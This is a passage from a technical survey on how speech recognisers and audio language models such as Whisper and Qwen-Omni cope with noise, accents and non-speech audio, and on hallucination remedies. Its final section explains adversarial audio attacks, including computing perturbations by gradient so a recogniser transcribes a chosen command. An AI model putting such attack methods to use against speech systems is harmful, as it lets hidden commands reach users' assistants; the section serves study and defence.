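- **Qwen2-Audio:** Alibaba started from Whisper large-v3's encoder and trained it further.
- **Ultravox:** Its developer, Fixie AI, also used a Whisper encoder.
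- **Phi-4-multimodal:** Microsoft used a different encoder, a conformer, which mixes convolutions with Transformer layers.
- **Gemini 2.0 Flash:** Google has not disclosed the encoder.

At least two of the four therefore have a Whisper encoder, and both handled babble worse than the cascade did, so the encoder alone can't explain the gap.

Whisper's decoder is plausibly part of the explanation. It learned from the same recordings as the encoder to turn unclear vectors into likely words. Audio language models lack this decoder and have to learn to do this from much less speech. Billa found signs of this in Ultravox. At the first layer of its language model, a simple classifier could recover only 3% of the spoken characters, compared with 50% in Qwen2-Audio, so Ultravox's language model apparently does much of the transcribing itself.

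The choice of language model may also have helped the cascade. For the noise figures, Billa paired Whisper with Qwen2.5-7B, which is newer than the Qwen2-7B in Qwen2-Audio and is a different model from the Llama in Ultravox. The noise test also used only two synthetic voices.

A more closely matched comparison gave the opposite result. Jung and Choi (2026), in *Analyzing Error Propagation in Korean Spoken QA with ASR-LLM Cascades*, compared Qwen2.5-Omni-7B with a cascade of Whisper large-v3 and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the language model that Qwen2.5-Omni is based on. The audio language model answered Korean questions better at every noise level. In noise, its F1 score, which measures word overlap with the right answer on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.058 higher on average and 0.112 higher at −10 decibels. Jung and Choi call this preliminary because they tested only one audio language model. Whisper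 was trained on far more English than Korean, which may have weakened the cascade.

Individual mistakes suggest why neither design is better in every case. *Robustness of Text-Only Adapted Speech LLMs for Spoken Semantic Parsing* (2026) gives examples at 5 decibels from Qwen2.5-Omni-3B and a Whisper cascade. In one, Whisper transcribed "Heat down" as "Feet down", and the cascade's language model, which had only the transcript, chose the wrong action. An audio language model never has to commit to one wording, so it can often still identify what the speaker wants. But in another example, Qwen2.5-Omni-3B identified the type of request and replaced "rap" with "rock", while the cascade got the exact word from a correct transcript.

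### Several sounds at once

Homes and streets usually have several noises at once. *RSA-Bench* (Zhang, Lin et al., 2026) mixed one to four environmental sounds into speech and tested 11 audio language models on six tasks. It grouped the sounds into four scenes: a pasture, bad weather, a classroom and the outdoors. Each sound had about the same average energy as the speech, so one sound gives a signal-to-noise ratio of about 0 decibels and four unrelated sounds give about −6 decibels.

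Alibaba's Qwen3-Omni had these results in the outdoor scene, which combines children playing, birdsong, a stream and footsteps. Higher is better in every row except the first.

| Task | Clean | One sound | Four sounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcription (word error rate, %) | 1.7 | 5.7 | 557.2 |
| Speaker's gender | 95.9 | 92.5 | 88.9 |
| Speaker's emotion | 47.2 | 34.1 | 34.1 |
| Spoken arithmetic problems | 91.0 | 63.0 | 5.0 |
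| Questions about a spoken passage | 81.0 | 80.8 | 73.5 |
| Spoken instructions | 82.6 | 70.2 | 17.8 |

Most of the errors behind the 557% word error rate must be added words. In heavy noise, some models repeated one word over and over, and others described the recording instead of transcribing it.

In Zhang and colleagues' table, the harm from noise seems to depend more on how much an answer relies on exact words than on whether the task tests reasoning or perception. They conclude that noise harms reasoning much more than perception. However, answering questions about a passage, which they class as reasoning, held up well, while recognising emotion, which they class as perception, suffered from a single added sound. A passage usually gives more than one clue to its meaning, but mishearing one number in an arithmetic problem makes the result wrong, however well the model reasons.

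The choice of scene mattered as much as the number of sounds. With three sounds from the classroom, such as typing, coughing and a ticking clock, Qwen3-Omni solved 72% of the arithmetic problems. It solved 29% with three sounds from bad weather and 18% with three from the outdoors. Zhang and colleagues suggest that children's voices are especially harmful because they resemble the speech the model has to follow. That is plausible, but the outdoor scene also contains a continuously flowing stream, and the published comparison doesn't test children's voices alone. Classroom sounds leave gaps in which the words are audible, much like the sparse sounds in Kovalev and Manocha's experiments.

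Denoising the audio first usually made results worse. With one classroom sound, Qwen2-Audio had a word error rate of 4.2%, and each of four denoising programs raised it, to between 5.6% and 12.9%. A few other scores improved slightly. For example, the denoiser DeepFilterNet raised the score on questions about a passage from 78.7 to 81.3. Denoisers remove some speech along with the noise, and they leave artefacts that may resemble the encoder's training data less than ordinary background sound does.

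How robust a model appears can depend on the task. In *Audio Judge*, Manakul, Gan and colleagues (2025) asked OpenAI's GPT-4o-Audio to compare pairs of spoken replies and pick the better one or call a tie. They then added white noise until the speech was only 1 decibel stronger than the noise. The model kept 85% of its judgements on replies it had chosen, 93% on those it had rejected and 73% of its ties. Random guessing among the three options would preserve about 33%.

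In tests by Zhang and colleagues, one outdoor sound at a similar level cut GPT-4o-Audio's score on arithmetic problems from 93% to 49%. A listener can miss many words of two long replies and still tell which is better, and a judgement that stays the same isn't necessarily correct. White noise is also only one kind of noise. Word error rate is an equally poor summary of GPT-4o-Audio's performance. The model had a 50% word error rate on clean audio but solved nearly all the clean arithmetic problems, so it probably wasn't transcribing word for word.

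### Accents and what the encoder does not explain

The British bank NatWest tested speech recognisers on questions its customers might ask an assistant. In *Mind the Accent Gap*, Haq, Rudovic and colleagues (2026) recorded 90 people asking about spending, budgets and shops, and kept 2,919 recordings. The speakers described their own accents, which the team sorted into four groups. A language model then turned each recogniser's transcript into a structured query about the customer's account.

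The team also simulated rooms and telephone lines. Reverberation, the echoes that a room adds to a sound, raised the average word error rate from 6.0% to 9.8%. Sounds in the simulated rooms took 0.3 to 0.8 seconds to fade by 60 decibels. Other people talking raised the average to 20.0%, and a combination of poor devices, audio compression and faint voices raised it to 28.6%.

Four of the systems allow a useful comparison. The figures are word error rates in per cent, averaged over all conditions:

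| System | Scottish | Southern English | Other British | Non-British |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper Turbo | 16.1 | 18.2 | 17.8 | 14.9 |
| Distil-Whisper | 16.7 | 17.7 | 18.8 | 16.4 |
| Qwen3-ASR, whole recording | 11.4 | 11.8 | 11.1 | 10.2 |
| Qwen3-ASR, one-second chunks | 22.2 | 12.9 | 13.3 | 12.8 |

According to Haq and colleagues, Whisper Turbo and Distil-Whisper differ only in decoder size. If so, both decoders receive the same vectors for a recording, and any difference in their transcripts arises after the encoder. Whisper Turbo had a slightly lower overall error rate, 16.7% against 17.4%. But it did worse than Distil-Whisper on Southern English and had a wider gap between its best and worst accent groups, 3.3 points against 2.4. The decoder therefore affects how evenly a system performs across accents, though errors the two systems share could still come from the encoder.

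Qwen3-ASR shows a much larger effect without any change to the network. It had almost no accent gap until it received audio in one-second chunks, which imitate live transcription and give the encoder less of the sentence to draw on. Its error rate on Scottish speech then nearly doubled, while the other groups' rates rose by less than 3 points.

Regional accents did not always produce the most errors. Both Whisper systems made fewer errors on Scottish speech than on Southern English. Each group had only 20 to 26 speakers, so a few unusual voices could shift its average. Training on British financial queries reduced the average error rate of NVIDIA's Nemotron, one of the weaker systems, from 18.2% to 16.1% and narrowed the gap between its accent groups from 2.3 to 1.5 points.

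Word error rate mostly predicted whether the assistant would produce the right query, with a correlation of −0.93 across systems, but errors in amounts and dates do more harm than errors in filler words. Some systems transcribed "60 days" as "sixteen" or "six", and the assistant then calculated spending over the wrong period without indicating a problem. Qwen3-ASR in one-second chunks had a word error rate of 49.8% with other people talking at 5 decibels, but most of the errors were extra filler, and the assistant still got 67% of the queries exactly right.

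An accent can also change a reply when the words stay the same. *VIBE* (Lin, Hirota and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 audio language models on recordings of 406 people reading the same English paragraph. Each speaker had one of six first languages, including Arabic, French and Korean. The models had to suggest hobbies for the speaker, invent a story, profile a shopper, cast an actor or assess a job candidate. The researchers counted how often particular traits appeared in the replies for each first-language group, then scored the difference between groups from 0 (identical) to 100.

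The average difference was 12.3 for hobbies and 2.3 for job assessments. Accent had a statistically significant effect in 19 of the 60 combinations of model and task. A second collection of accented speech, with 24 speakers, produced a similar ranking of the models (correlation 0.76).

A low score doesn't prove that a model is fair, because most models rated nearly every job candidate as average, which leaves little room for groups to differ. The experiment also doesn't show whether a model responds to the accent itself or mishears more words from some speakers and bases its reply on the errors, and only mishearing could affect a cascade.

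### Teaching a model to answer as if the noise were absent

A developer can try to reduce the damage without reducing the drift. *EchoDistill* (Luo, Luo and colleagues, 2026) starts with two copies of an audio language model. One copy, the teacher, receives a clean recording and stays fixed. The other, the student, receives the same recording with noise and is trained to answer as the teacher would.

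The student first writes several answers to a question about the noisy audio. For each position *t* in an answer, both copies then calculate how likely every possible next token is, given the answer so far. Training reduces the average difference between them:

*D* = (1/*n*) Σₜ KL(*q*ₜ ‖ *p*ₜ)

Here *n* is the number of tokens in the answer, *q*ₜ is the teacher's set of probabilities and *p*ₜ is the student's. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is 0 when the two sets are identical and grows as they differ more. Because the comparison is made on the student's own answers, it shows at which word the noise starts to move the student's predictions away from the teacher's.

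A second part of the training rewards correct answers and makes them more likely relative to the student's other attempts. Only correct answers earn a bonus when *D* is small, so this part doesn't reward the student for agreeing with a mistaken teacher.

EchoDistill raised Qwen2.5-Omni's accuracy from 59.3% to 62.9% on 3,600 multiple-choice questions about speech, music and other sounds at −10 decibels, where the noise has about three times the amplitude of the wanted sound. Ordinary training on noisy examples reached 60.3%. EchoDistill also raised accuracy on clean audio, from 76.6% to 77.6%. It closed about 21% of the original gap between clean and noisy audio, but the trained model still scored 14.6 points lower in noise than on clean recordings. The other two models improved less, by 0.2 and 0.9 points on average.

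Even the trained model's score of 62.9% overstates how much information it gets from the recordings. On a subset of 1,200 questions, it scored 63.3% with the noisy recordings and 59.3% when Luo, Luo and colleagues replaced them with silence. The wording of the questions and answer options evidently accounts for most of the score, and the sound adds only about 4 points at this noise level.

The benefit also depends heavily on the level and type of disturbance. On that subset, the gain over the original model was 6.0 points at −10 decibels, 1.2 points at 0 and almost nothing at 5. At 10 decibels, the trained model did slightly worse than the original. At −10 decibels, the trained model gained 2.0 points on types of noise left out of its training. Across 15 tests with reverberation, clipping, filtering, reduced bandwidth and audio compression, accuracy fell by an average of 0.5 points, a change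 too small to distinguish from chance. All the training examples had added noise, whereas a room changes the speech itself by overlapping it with echoes.

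## Silence and other sound without speech

A speech recogniser can lose words in noise, and it can also produce text from a recording in which nobody speaks. Hallucination here means such text. It differs from mishearing, where the wrong words still sound something like the right ones, as when a recogniser turns "the sky" into "this guy". The two are easy to tell apart in a recording without speech, because the correct transcript is empty and any word the model produces is a hallucination. Word error rate doesn't work for such recordings, because there are no spoken words to divide by, so researchers instead measure the share of clips for which a model produces text.

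### What Whisper writes when nobody speaks

*Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio* (Barański, Jasiński et al., 2025) tested Whisper large-v3 on 301,317 files without speech. Most came from public collections of everyday sounds, excluding clips labelled as containing speech, singing, other human voices or music. The rest were white noise, pink noise and pure silence, lasting from 0.1 to 30 seconds. Whisper output words for 40.3% of the files.

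"Thank you" made up 25% of the hallucinations and "thanks for watching" another 10%. Others credited a subtitling community or welcomed viewers to a channel, and a few were obscene. Barański and colleagues trace many of these phrases to Whisper's training on video transcripts. Subtitles may thank viewers while only music is playing, and a network trained on such examples can learn to associate the phrase with the music. However, "Meow", which was among the 15 most common results, may often have been an accurate caption for a recording of a cat.

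The type of sound made only a moderate difference, with hallucination rates ranging from 31% to 49% across six broad categories. Length had a larger effect. When 200 of the recordings were cut or extended, Whisper hallucinated on 52% at one second, 12% at 10 seconds and 62% at 30 seconds. It often wrote different text for the same sound at a different length, so a particular noise doesn't reliably trigger a particular phrase.

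Hallucinations can also appear in transcripts of real speech. Barański and colleagues took 80 short recordings that Whisper transcribed correctly and added 30 seconds of other sound before the speech, after it or on both sides. A repeating loop or a known stock phrase appeared in 44.5% of the resulting transcripts.

*Careless Whisper* (Koenecke, Choi and colleagues, 2024) had earlier brought the problem to wider notice. The study examined Whisper's transcripts of 13,140 short recordings of people with and without aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke. About 1% of the transcripts contained invented phrases or sentences, and 38% of those included something harmful, such as violence or a made-up illness. Invented text appeared in 1.7% of transcripts for speakers with aphasia and 1.2% for the others. Pauses and other stretches without a voice took up 41% of the recordings of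 people with aphasia and 15% of the control group's.

Koenecke and colleagues believed at the time that only OpenAI's Whisper had this problem, because services from five other companies hallucinated nothing on the 187 recordings where Whisper had failed. However, testing only on recordings where Whisper failed favours every other system. Newer recognisers also hallucinate. In *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026), a study of whispered speech, Qwen3-ASR produced text for 25% of noise-only files and FunASR for 29%.

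Whisper has a built-in filter against hallucinations. It discards the text for a segment only if both the probability that the segment contains no speech is above 0.6 and the average log-probability of the text's tokens is below −1 (a probability of about 37% per token). A hallucination with a high average token probability therefore passes the filter.

Whisper's internal vectors are a better warning sign of hallucination than its confidence measures. *From Text Metrics to Model Internals* (Jasiński, Barański et al., 2026) used transcripts of business conference calls in which people had marked the hallucinations. A classifier using only Whisper's confidence measures had an F1 score of 24%, while one using the decoder's internal vectors reached 62%.

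### Encoder or decoder

When a model transcribes words from audio that contains no speech, the decoder is a likely cause. It writes a transcript one token at a time, using the encoder's vectors and the text so far, and stops when it produces an end marker. If the vectors contain no words, the decoder can generate text from patterns in its training transcripts.

Wang, Alhmoud and colleagues (2025), in *Calm-Whisper*, tested this by disabling self-attention heads in the decoder of Whisper large-v3. Attention heads are the units in a Transformer layer that determine how much each position draws on the others, and the decoder's self-attention heads draw on the text so far, not directly on the sound. On the 8,732 street-noise clips in UrbanSound8K, disabling heads 1, 6 and 11 together reduced the share of clips for which the model produced any text from 99.97% to 24.10%.

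The team apparently disabled 96 of the decoder's 640 heads rather than just three, because each of the 32 layers has its own heads 1, 6 and 11. The heads also interact. When the team also disabled head 0, which had seemed to contribute to hallucination on its own, the rate rose again to 28.91%.

Wang and colleagues also tested Conformer-CTC, a recogniser that labels each moment of sound with a piece of text or a blank and has no decoder like Whisper's. It produced text for 13.52% of the clips. This is consistent with Whisper's decoder contributing to its false transcriptions, although the two systems also differ in their encoders and training data.

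The decoder may even receive the information that nobody is speaking. In *Beyond Transcription*, Glazer, Segal-Feldman and colleagues (2025) trained linear classifiers on the decoder's vectors for the last token of a transcript. In layers 10 to 28, the classifiers separated speech from other sound without error, even though the team had concentrated on non-speech sounds that Whisper transcribes as coherent words. But by the last token, the decoder has already written a stock phrase such as "thank you", so the classifiers might be detecting that phrase rather than the absence of speech.

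The evidence against the encoder comes from *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* (Aparin, Popov and colleagues, 2026). They trained linear classifiers to predict, from the encoder's vectors alone, which non-speech clips would get past Whisper's filter. The predictions improved in deeper layers. Averaged over all layers of large-v3, the classifiers would rank a clip that passed the filter above one that didn't about 77% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Aparin and colleagues describe the two groups as linearly separable, but a clean separation would give a figure close to 100%.

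This result shows that a simple linear rule can find much of the difference between the two groups in the encoder's vectors, before the decoder produces any text. It can't show whether the fault is in the encoder or the decoder. Aparin and colleagues switched off random sampling, so the decoder's output depended entirely on those vectors. The vectors therefore had to contain whatever distinguished the two groups, even if the fault was entirely in the decoder.

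Interventions have a similar limitation. Changing the encoder's vectors reduces hallucination, but so does disabling heads in the decoder, so neither result shows which part is at fault. Together, the experiments suggest that the fault arises from how the two parts interact, with the encoder giving some noises vectors that the decoder tends to turn into words. Their roles also overlap. Glazer and colleagues studied errors in which Whisper writes a more likely word than the one spoken, such as "white rice" for "white lice", and found that this bias towards context already emerges in the encoder.

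Whisper still writes words for audio without speech when its decoder is smaller. *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (Zolkepli, 2026) compared large-v3 with Whisper Turbo, which has four decoder layers instead of 32. Turbo wrote words for 96.7% of music clips and large-v3 for 97.0%. On other sounds without speech, the rates were 80.7% for Turbo and 89.9% for large-v3.

An audio language model built on Whisper's encoder leaves out Whisper's decoder but probably still has the problem. The encoder still produces vectors for a humming fridge, and the language model that receives them generates fluent text, as Whisper's decoder does.

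### Remedies and what they cost

The simplest remedies leave the network unchanged. A voice activity detector, which is a separate program, finds the stretches of a recording that contain speech and passes only those to the recogniser. When Barański and colleagues mixed speech with sounds they had not used before, Whisper's word error rate was 104.8%. The Silero detector reduced it to 8.0%. Deleting loops and known stock phrases from the finished transcript reduced it to 17.1%, and using both methods brought it to 6.5%.

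Neither remedy fully solves the problem. Wang and colleagues cite a test in which Silero classified only 61% of environmental sounds correctly. A list of phrases misses hallucinations that aren't on it and deletes "thanks for watching" when somebody really says it.

Other remedies change how the model itself works. The table shows results for Whisper large-v3, with word error rates on the same collection of clearly read English.

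| Remedy | What it changes | Test sounds | Hallucination rate, % | Word error rate, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disabling three heads | Decoder | Street noise | 99.97 → 24.10 | 2.12 → 3.57 |
| Retraining those heads | Decoder | Street noise | 99.97 → 15.51 | 2.12 → 2.19 |
| Steering at two layers | Encoder's vectors | Three mixed collections | 86.88 → 27.33 | 2.11 → 3.70 |
| Gated projection | Decoder's vectors | Street noise | 76.08 → 2.74 | 4.06 → 6.17 |
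| Retraining with spoken stock phrases | Model weights | 42 clips of near-silence | 61.9 → 2.4 | 3.5 → 4.1 |

Each row shows how a remedy did in its own test, so the rows can't be used to rank the remedies. With the same model and the same street noise, the starting rate is 99.97% in one study and 76.08% in another because the researchers counted different things. Wang and colleagues counted any output, while the projection study counted only text that remained after filtering out clips with a high no-speech probability. In Zolkepli's test on near-silence, large-v3 wrote words for 61.9% of the clips but produced some output, if only a full stop, for all of them.

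**Steering** adds a correction to the encoder's vectors while the model is running. In the simplest version, Aparin and colleagues replaced each vector *h* with

*h*′ = *h* + *α*(*m*₀ − *m*₁)

where *m*₁ is the average vector for clips that led to hallucinations, *m*₀ is the average for clips that didn't, and *α* sets the strength. This reduced the rate only from 86.88% to 82.37%. The drop to 27.33% required a sparse autoencoder. Aparin and colleagues selected the ten features that best predicted hallucination and shifted those at two layers of the encoder.

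The character error rate on one set of Chinese recordings rose from 9.3% to 59.9%, probably in part because the autoencoder was not trained on Chinese. For English, steering only the last layer looks like a better trade-off, with a hallucination rate of 29.0% and a word error rate of 2.4%. Both hallucination rates depend on Whisper's own filter, so some of the improvement may come from changes in *p* and *l* rather than from empty transcripts.

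**Projection** acts in the decoder. Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala (2026), in *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection*, compared the decoder's vectors for noises that produced text with those for noises that produced none. From the differences they extracted four main directions, the rows of a matrix *B*, and then removed the part of each vector that lies along them:

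*h*′ = *h* − *α*(*hB*ᵀ)*B*

At *α* = 1, projection removes everything along those directions. Projection raises the no-speech probability for many noises, so the filter discards text it would otherwise have kept.

Projection also discards some real speech. When Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala applied it to every recording, hallucination on street noise fell to 0.87%, but the filter rejected 10.5% of clips of clear speech, compared with 0.04% before. The gated version, which runs Whisper normally first and applies projection only if the no-speech probability is at least 0.05, rejected 2.9% of the speech clips. In the same study, an ordinary voice activity detector reduced hallucination nearly as well, to an average of 5.2% over three collections, compared with 4.1% for gated projection. It rejected no speech. Projection is therefore most attractive where a separate detector is impractical.

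**Retraining** changes the weights, so it adds no step when the model runs. Wang and colleagues trained heads 1, 6 and 11 on 105 hours of sound without speech, with an empty transcript as the target. This worked better than disabling the heads and did less harm to the transcription of real speech. When they trained the whole decoder on the same material, hallucination fell to 0.01%, but the word error rate rose to 100% because the model had practically stopped transcribing.

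Zolkepli warns that less extreme versions of this failure are easy to miss. The Malaysian company Mesolitica trained a version of Whisper Turbo on data that included sound without speech. The resulting model output words for only 16.7% of near-silent clips and 9.3% of other non-speech sounds. But it correctly transcribed only 41% of spoken stock phrases, compared with 68% for the original Turbo, and it returned nothing for 58% of clips containing repeated speech. Training on noise with empty transcripts can teach a model to output less text in general without teaching it to recognise when nobody is speaking.

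Zolkepli's solution is to also train on 22,845 synthesised clips in which a voice actually says the stock phrases. Zolkepli retrained large-v3 in 33 configurations, each once with these clips and once without. With the clips, the model wrote words for fewer voice-free recordings in 31 of the 33 pairs and recovered more spoken phrases in 32.

The best version reduced hallucination on near-silence from 61.9% to 2.4%, or from 26 of the 42 clips to one. On 4,421 real recordings without voices, the rate fell from 99.9% to 47.8%. The initial rate was unusually high because Zolkepli had collected many of these recordings for the very reason that Whisper failed on them. The model also recovered 82.7% of spoken stock phrases, up from 69.8%, though the test phrases were synthetic, like those in training. The average character error rate across 58 languages rose from 30.5% to 39.8%, an increase that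 testing only in English would have missed.

### Audio language models without evidence

Some audio language models also invent speech. *MECAT* (2025) compares how several models described two clips without speech. MiMo-Audio reported a male voice saying "Thank you" in one of them, and Step-Audio 2 mini reported "Oh no, I'm sorry." Qwen3-Omni-Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro found no speech in either clip. Two clips are too few to establish how often this error happens.

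Mousavi, Ivry and colleagues (2026), in *AnchorPrompt*, tested on a larger scale whether models decline to answer once the evidence is gone. They gave Qwen2.5-Omni, Qwen3-Omni and Audio Flamingo 3 multiple-choice questions about recordings. In one condition they replaced the whole recording with silence, and in another they added white noise at −20 decibels, which gives the noise ten times the amplitude of the original sound. This makes a well-founded answer very unlikely, though not impossible for every question.

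They also developed AnchorPrompt, a remedy that inserts eight trained vectors between the audio and the question. Training teaches the model to keep its original answer under moderate disturbances and to reply "cannot determine" when the recording is silent or has noise at −20 decibels. The table shows results on 2,560 questions about animals, emotions, speakers' gender and languages.

| Share of questions, % | Qwen2.5-Omni | Qwen3-Omni | Audio Flamingo 3 |
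|---|---|---|---|
| Answered from silence | 59.1 | 26.0 | 100 |
| Answered from silence, with AnchorPrompt | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Answered in noise at −20 decibels | 32.4 | 11.7 | 100 |
| Answered in that noise, with AnchorPrompt | 3.7 | 3.3 | 9.0 |
| Declined on the clean recording | 16.2 | 10.3 | 0.0 |
| Declined on the clean recording, with AnchorPrompt | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 |

Without the remedy, Audio Flamingo 3 always picked an option. The two Qwen models declined some questions, but not reliably the unanswerable ones. Qwen2.5-Omni answered more than half of the questions when given pure silence and declined 16% of those with an intact recording. Both Qwen models also answered more often when given silence than when given heavy noise, even though silence contains no evidence.

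A written instruction to answer only from audible evidence helped little. With the instruction, Qwen2.5-Omni answered less often when the audio was silent (41.5% of the time), but it declined 24.7% of questions about clean recordings. The instruction barely changed how often the other two models answered when the audio was silent.

AnchorPrompt succeeded even though Mousavi and colleagues left all of the models' own weights unchanged and added their eight vectors after the encoder. The encoder's output for silence must therefore already have differed enough from its output for ordinary sound, but the models lacked a link between that difference and a refusal.

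However, the trained models may not recognise missing evidence more generally. Their training included both silence and noise at −20 decibels, so the test measures how well they learned to refuse in those two conditions. It doesn't show how they would respond to a clear recording that lacks the answer, such as one where only a cat is audible but the question is about a dog.

Common scoring methods also reward guessing. For example, Mousavi and colleagues count a refusal as wrong when they calculate accuracy, so a model that guesses when the audio is silent can score higher than one that declines to answer.

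## Designed noise and random noise

Whisper outputs words for many recordings that contain only noise. An attacker can also compute a short burst of noise that makes Whisper output nothing when somebody is speaking clearly. Designed and random noise may sound alike to a listener, but designed noise is far more damaging at the same level because the attacker picks the value of every sample for its effect on the model.

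### Small changes that add up

Take a model that multiplies each of *n* samples by its own weight and adds up the results to get a score. All the weights have the same size *w*, but some are positive and others negative. Now change every sample by the same small amount *ε*, either up or down:

- If the directions are random, most of the changes cancel out. The shift in the score averages zero, and its typical (root-mean-square) size is *wε*√*n*.
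- If an attacker moves each sample up where its weight is positive and down where its weight is negative, nothing cancels out and the score shifts by *wεn*.

The aligned changes move the score √*n* times as far as the random ones typically do. One second of sound has 16,000 samples, so the factor is about 126. With *w* = 0.01 and *ε* = 0.001, the aligned changes shift the score by 0.16 and the random ones typically by 0.0013. Both perturbations have the same energy, so they have the same signal-to-noise ratio.

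The limit on the change to each sample stays the same however long the recording is, but the largest possible shift in a linear model's output grows with the number of samples, *n*. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) made this argument about image classifiers in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, at a time when others attributed adversarial examples to the extreme non-linearity of deep networks.

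The same arithmetic explains why training on random noise gives little protection. Random changes barely move the score, so they rarely produce a difficult example for the network to learn from. Goodfellow and colleagues tested this on pictures of handwritten digits. Their network misclassified 89.4% of pictures with designed perturbations. After training with random noise of the same maximum size, it misclassified 86.2% or 90.4% of them, depending on the kind of noise. Training on designed perturbations cut the error rate to 17.9%.

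An attacker doesn't need full control of the sound. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, studied attackers who can change the input only by combining *m* randomly chosen directions out of *d*. For a linear classifier, they proved that the smallest successful perturbation is about √(*d*/*m*) times as large as with full control. With 160 directions out of 16,000, that factor is only 10. Random noise is the case *m* = 1, where the factor is again about 126.

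### From the output back to the waveform

In an encoder, the effect of changing one sample depends on the rest of the recording, so samples have no fixed weights. The nearest equivalent is the gradient, which gives the rate at which the output changes when each sample increases very slightly.

Suppose an attacker wants "lock the door" to come out as "open the door". They first define a loss, a number that is high when the model considers the wanted text unlikely. They then work backwards through the model, calculating at each stage how much the loss would change if each number entering that stage rose a little:

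1. The first calculation runs from the text probabilities back to the encoder's output, and gives a slope for every number in every vector.
2. The next runs back through the encoder's layers to the spectrogram. Because these layers mix positions, even a cell in a pause can have a slope that matters for a word spoken seconds later.
3. The last runs from the spectrogram to the waveform. Each sample lies in two or three overlapping windows and affects many frequency bands in each, so its slope is the sum of its effects on all those cells. The logarithm makes a given change in energy count for more in a quiet cell than in a loud one.

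The attacker can do this calculation even though the spectrogram discards phase. Many waveforms share one spectrogram, but the attacker only needs to know which way to adjust the waveform they already have.

Developers use the same calculation in training to adjust the model's weights, whereas an attacker leaves the weights fixed and adjusts the sound. The gradient changes with each small step, so the attacker recalculates it before taking the next one.

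### Carlini and Wagner's attack

Earlier attacks on neural speech recognisers could cause errors or swap a phrase for one that sounded similar. In *Audio Adversarial Examples*, Carlini and Wagner (2018) made Mozilla's version of DeepSpeech, a recurrent network that predates Whisper, transcribe a recording as any sentence they chose. They calculated gradients all the way back to the waveform.

The experiment used 100 recordings of volunteers, with 10 different wrong target transcripts for each. Every attempt succeeded. On average, the largest change to any sample was 31 decibels below the loudest sample of the recording, or about one thirty-fifth of its size. This figure compares peaks, so it isn't a signal-to-noise ratio. 95% of the perturbations were between 15 and 45 decibels below the recording.

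The perturbation had to be about 0.1 decibels louder for each extra character in the target sentence. Hiding a sentence in classical music required a louder perturbation, at 20 decibels below the music. Getting speech transcribed as silence required the quietest, at more than 45 decibels below the speech.

Carlini and Wagner's attack required the complete model and about an hour of computing per recording, and it stopped working when the recording was played through a loudspeaker. Random noise could also defeat it, even when the noise was too faint to change the transcripts of ordinary recordings. This is probably because the attack searches for the quietest perturbation that works, which leaves the recording barely within the range of sounds that the model transcribes as the target sentence. The perturbation had to be about 10 decibels louder to withstand random noise.

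A much newer attack on speech language models has a similar weakness. The perturbation in *Never Stop Speaking* (2026) still worked with a little added random noise, but its effect faded once the noise was about as large as the perturbation.

Carlini and Wagner's experiments also show the limits of the comparison with a linear score. They moved every sample once, in the direction given by the gradient. At first the loss fell faster than it did toward a perturbation known to work, but the improvement soon stopped. A single step could cause an error but not produce a chosen sentence.

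*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that networks were more non-linear in the directions that attackers use than in random ones, which contradicts an assumption of the linear explanation. Fawzi and colleagues extended their √*d* rule to non-linear classifiers, and it matched deep networks well in their experiments. But their proof requires that the boundary between two answers curve only slightly, and nobody has established this for a speech encoder. Many coordinated small changes can still add up to a large one in an encoder, but the factor of 126 does not necessarily apply to Whisper.

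### Whisper under both kinds of noise

Olivier and Raj (2022), in *There is more than one kind of robustness*, tested the first release of Whisper on 75 recordings of read English. They added either white noise as strong as the speech or designed noise at 35 or 40 decibels. For comparison, they ran the same tests on a recogniser from the SpeechBrain project that had learned only from read English. The table gives word error rates in per cent.

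| Model | Clean | White noise, 0 dB | Designed noise, 40 dB | Designed noise, 35 dB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpeechBrain | 2.4 | 89.1 | 63.2 | 75.9 |
| Whisper tiny | 5.8 | 93.2 | 96.1 | 103 |
| Whisper small | 2.0 | 52.0 | 61.5 | 75.4 |
| Whisper large | 1.6 | 32.6 | 34.1 | 45.3 |

Whisper large made about as many errors with designed noise at 40 decibels as with white noise at 0 decibels, although the designed noise had only a hundredth of the amplitude. This ratio is close to the factor of 126 only by coincidence, because a linear score would give a larger factor for recordings longer than a second, and word error rate isn't linear.

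The comparison between SpeechBrain and Whisper small is more informative, because the two are similar in size and in accuracy on clean speech. Whisper small made far fewer errors in white noise, but the two did almost equally badly under designed noise. Whisper's huge and varied training set had evidently made it robust to ordinary noise, but not to noise computed to make it fail. Larger Whisper models did better under both kinds of noise.

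Olivier and Raj also tried to make Whisper transcribe 17 recordings as a command to open a particular website, and succeeded on 14 with Whisper large. They write that they counted only perturbations with a signal-to-noise ratio above 30 decibels, but the average ratio they report for this model is 26.6, so some of the successful perturbations must have been louder than this limit allows.

Adding random noise before transcription undid part of the damage. For Whisper base, it cut the word error rate under designed noise at 35 decibels from 90.3% to 35.6%, but raised the rate on recordings without designed noise from 3.4% to 9.6%.

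Later work has confirmed the gap on other recognisers. In *Hearing the Unspoken*, Xie, Cullen and colleagues (2026) compared both kinds of noise at the same level of 20 decibels in a three-second stretch of each recording. The recogniser, a version of wav2vec 2.0, had a word error rate of about 2% on clean speech. White noise changed that rate by at most 0.2 percentage points, while perturbations computed separately for each recording raised it to between 12% and 17%.

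Their own attack reached 35.6%. It uses the first second of speech to predict the next words with a language model, then generates a perturbation for the following three seconds. The attacker in the previous comparison did less harm, even though it had the whole recording and could have used the same perturbation, so its step-by-step search must have stopped well short of the worst one. Error rates under designed noise are therefore best read as minimums, since a better search might find a more harmful perturbation.

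The figure of 35.6% also applies only if the perturbation is ready instantly. The program takes 0.6 seconds on average to produce one. When Xie and colleagues allowed for delays of half a second or a second, the word error rate was between 11% and 21%.

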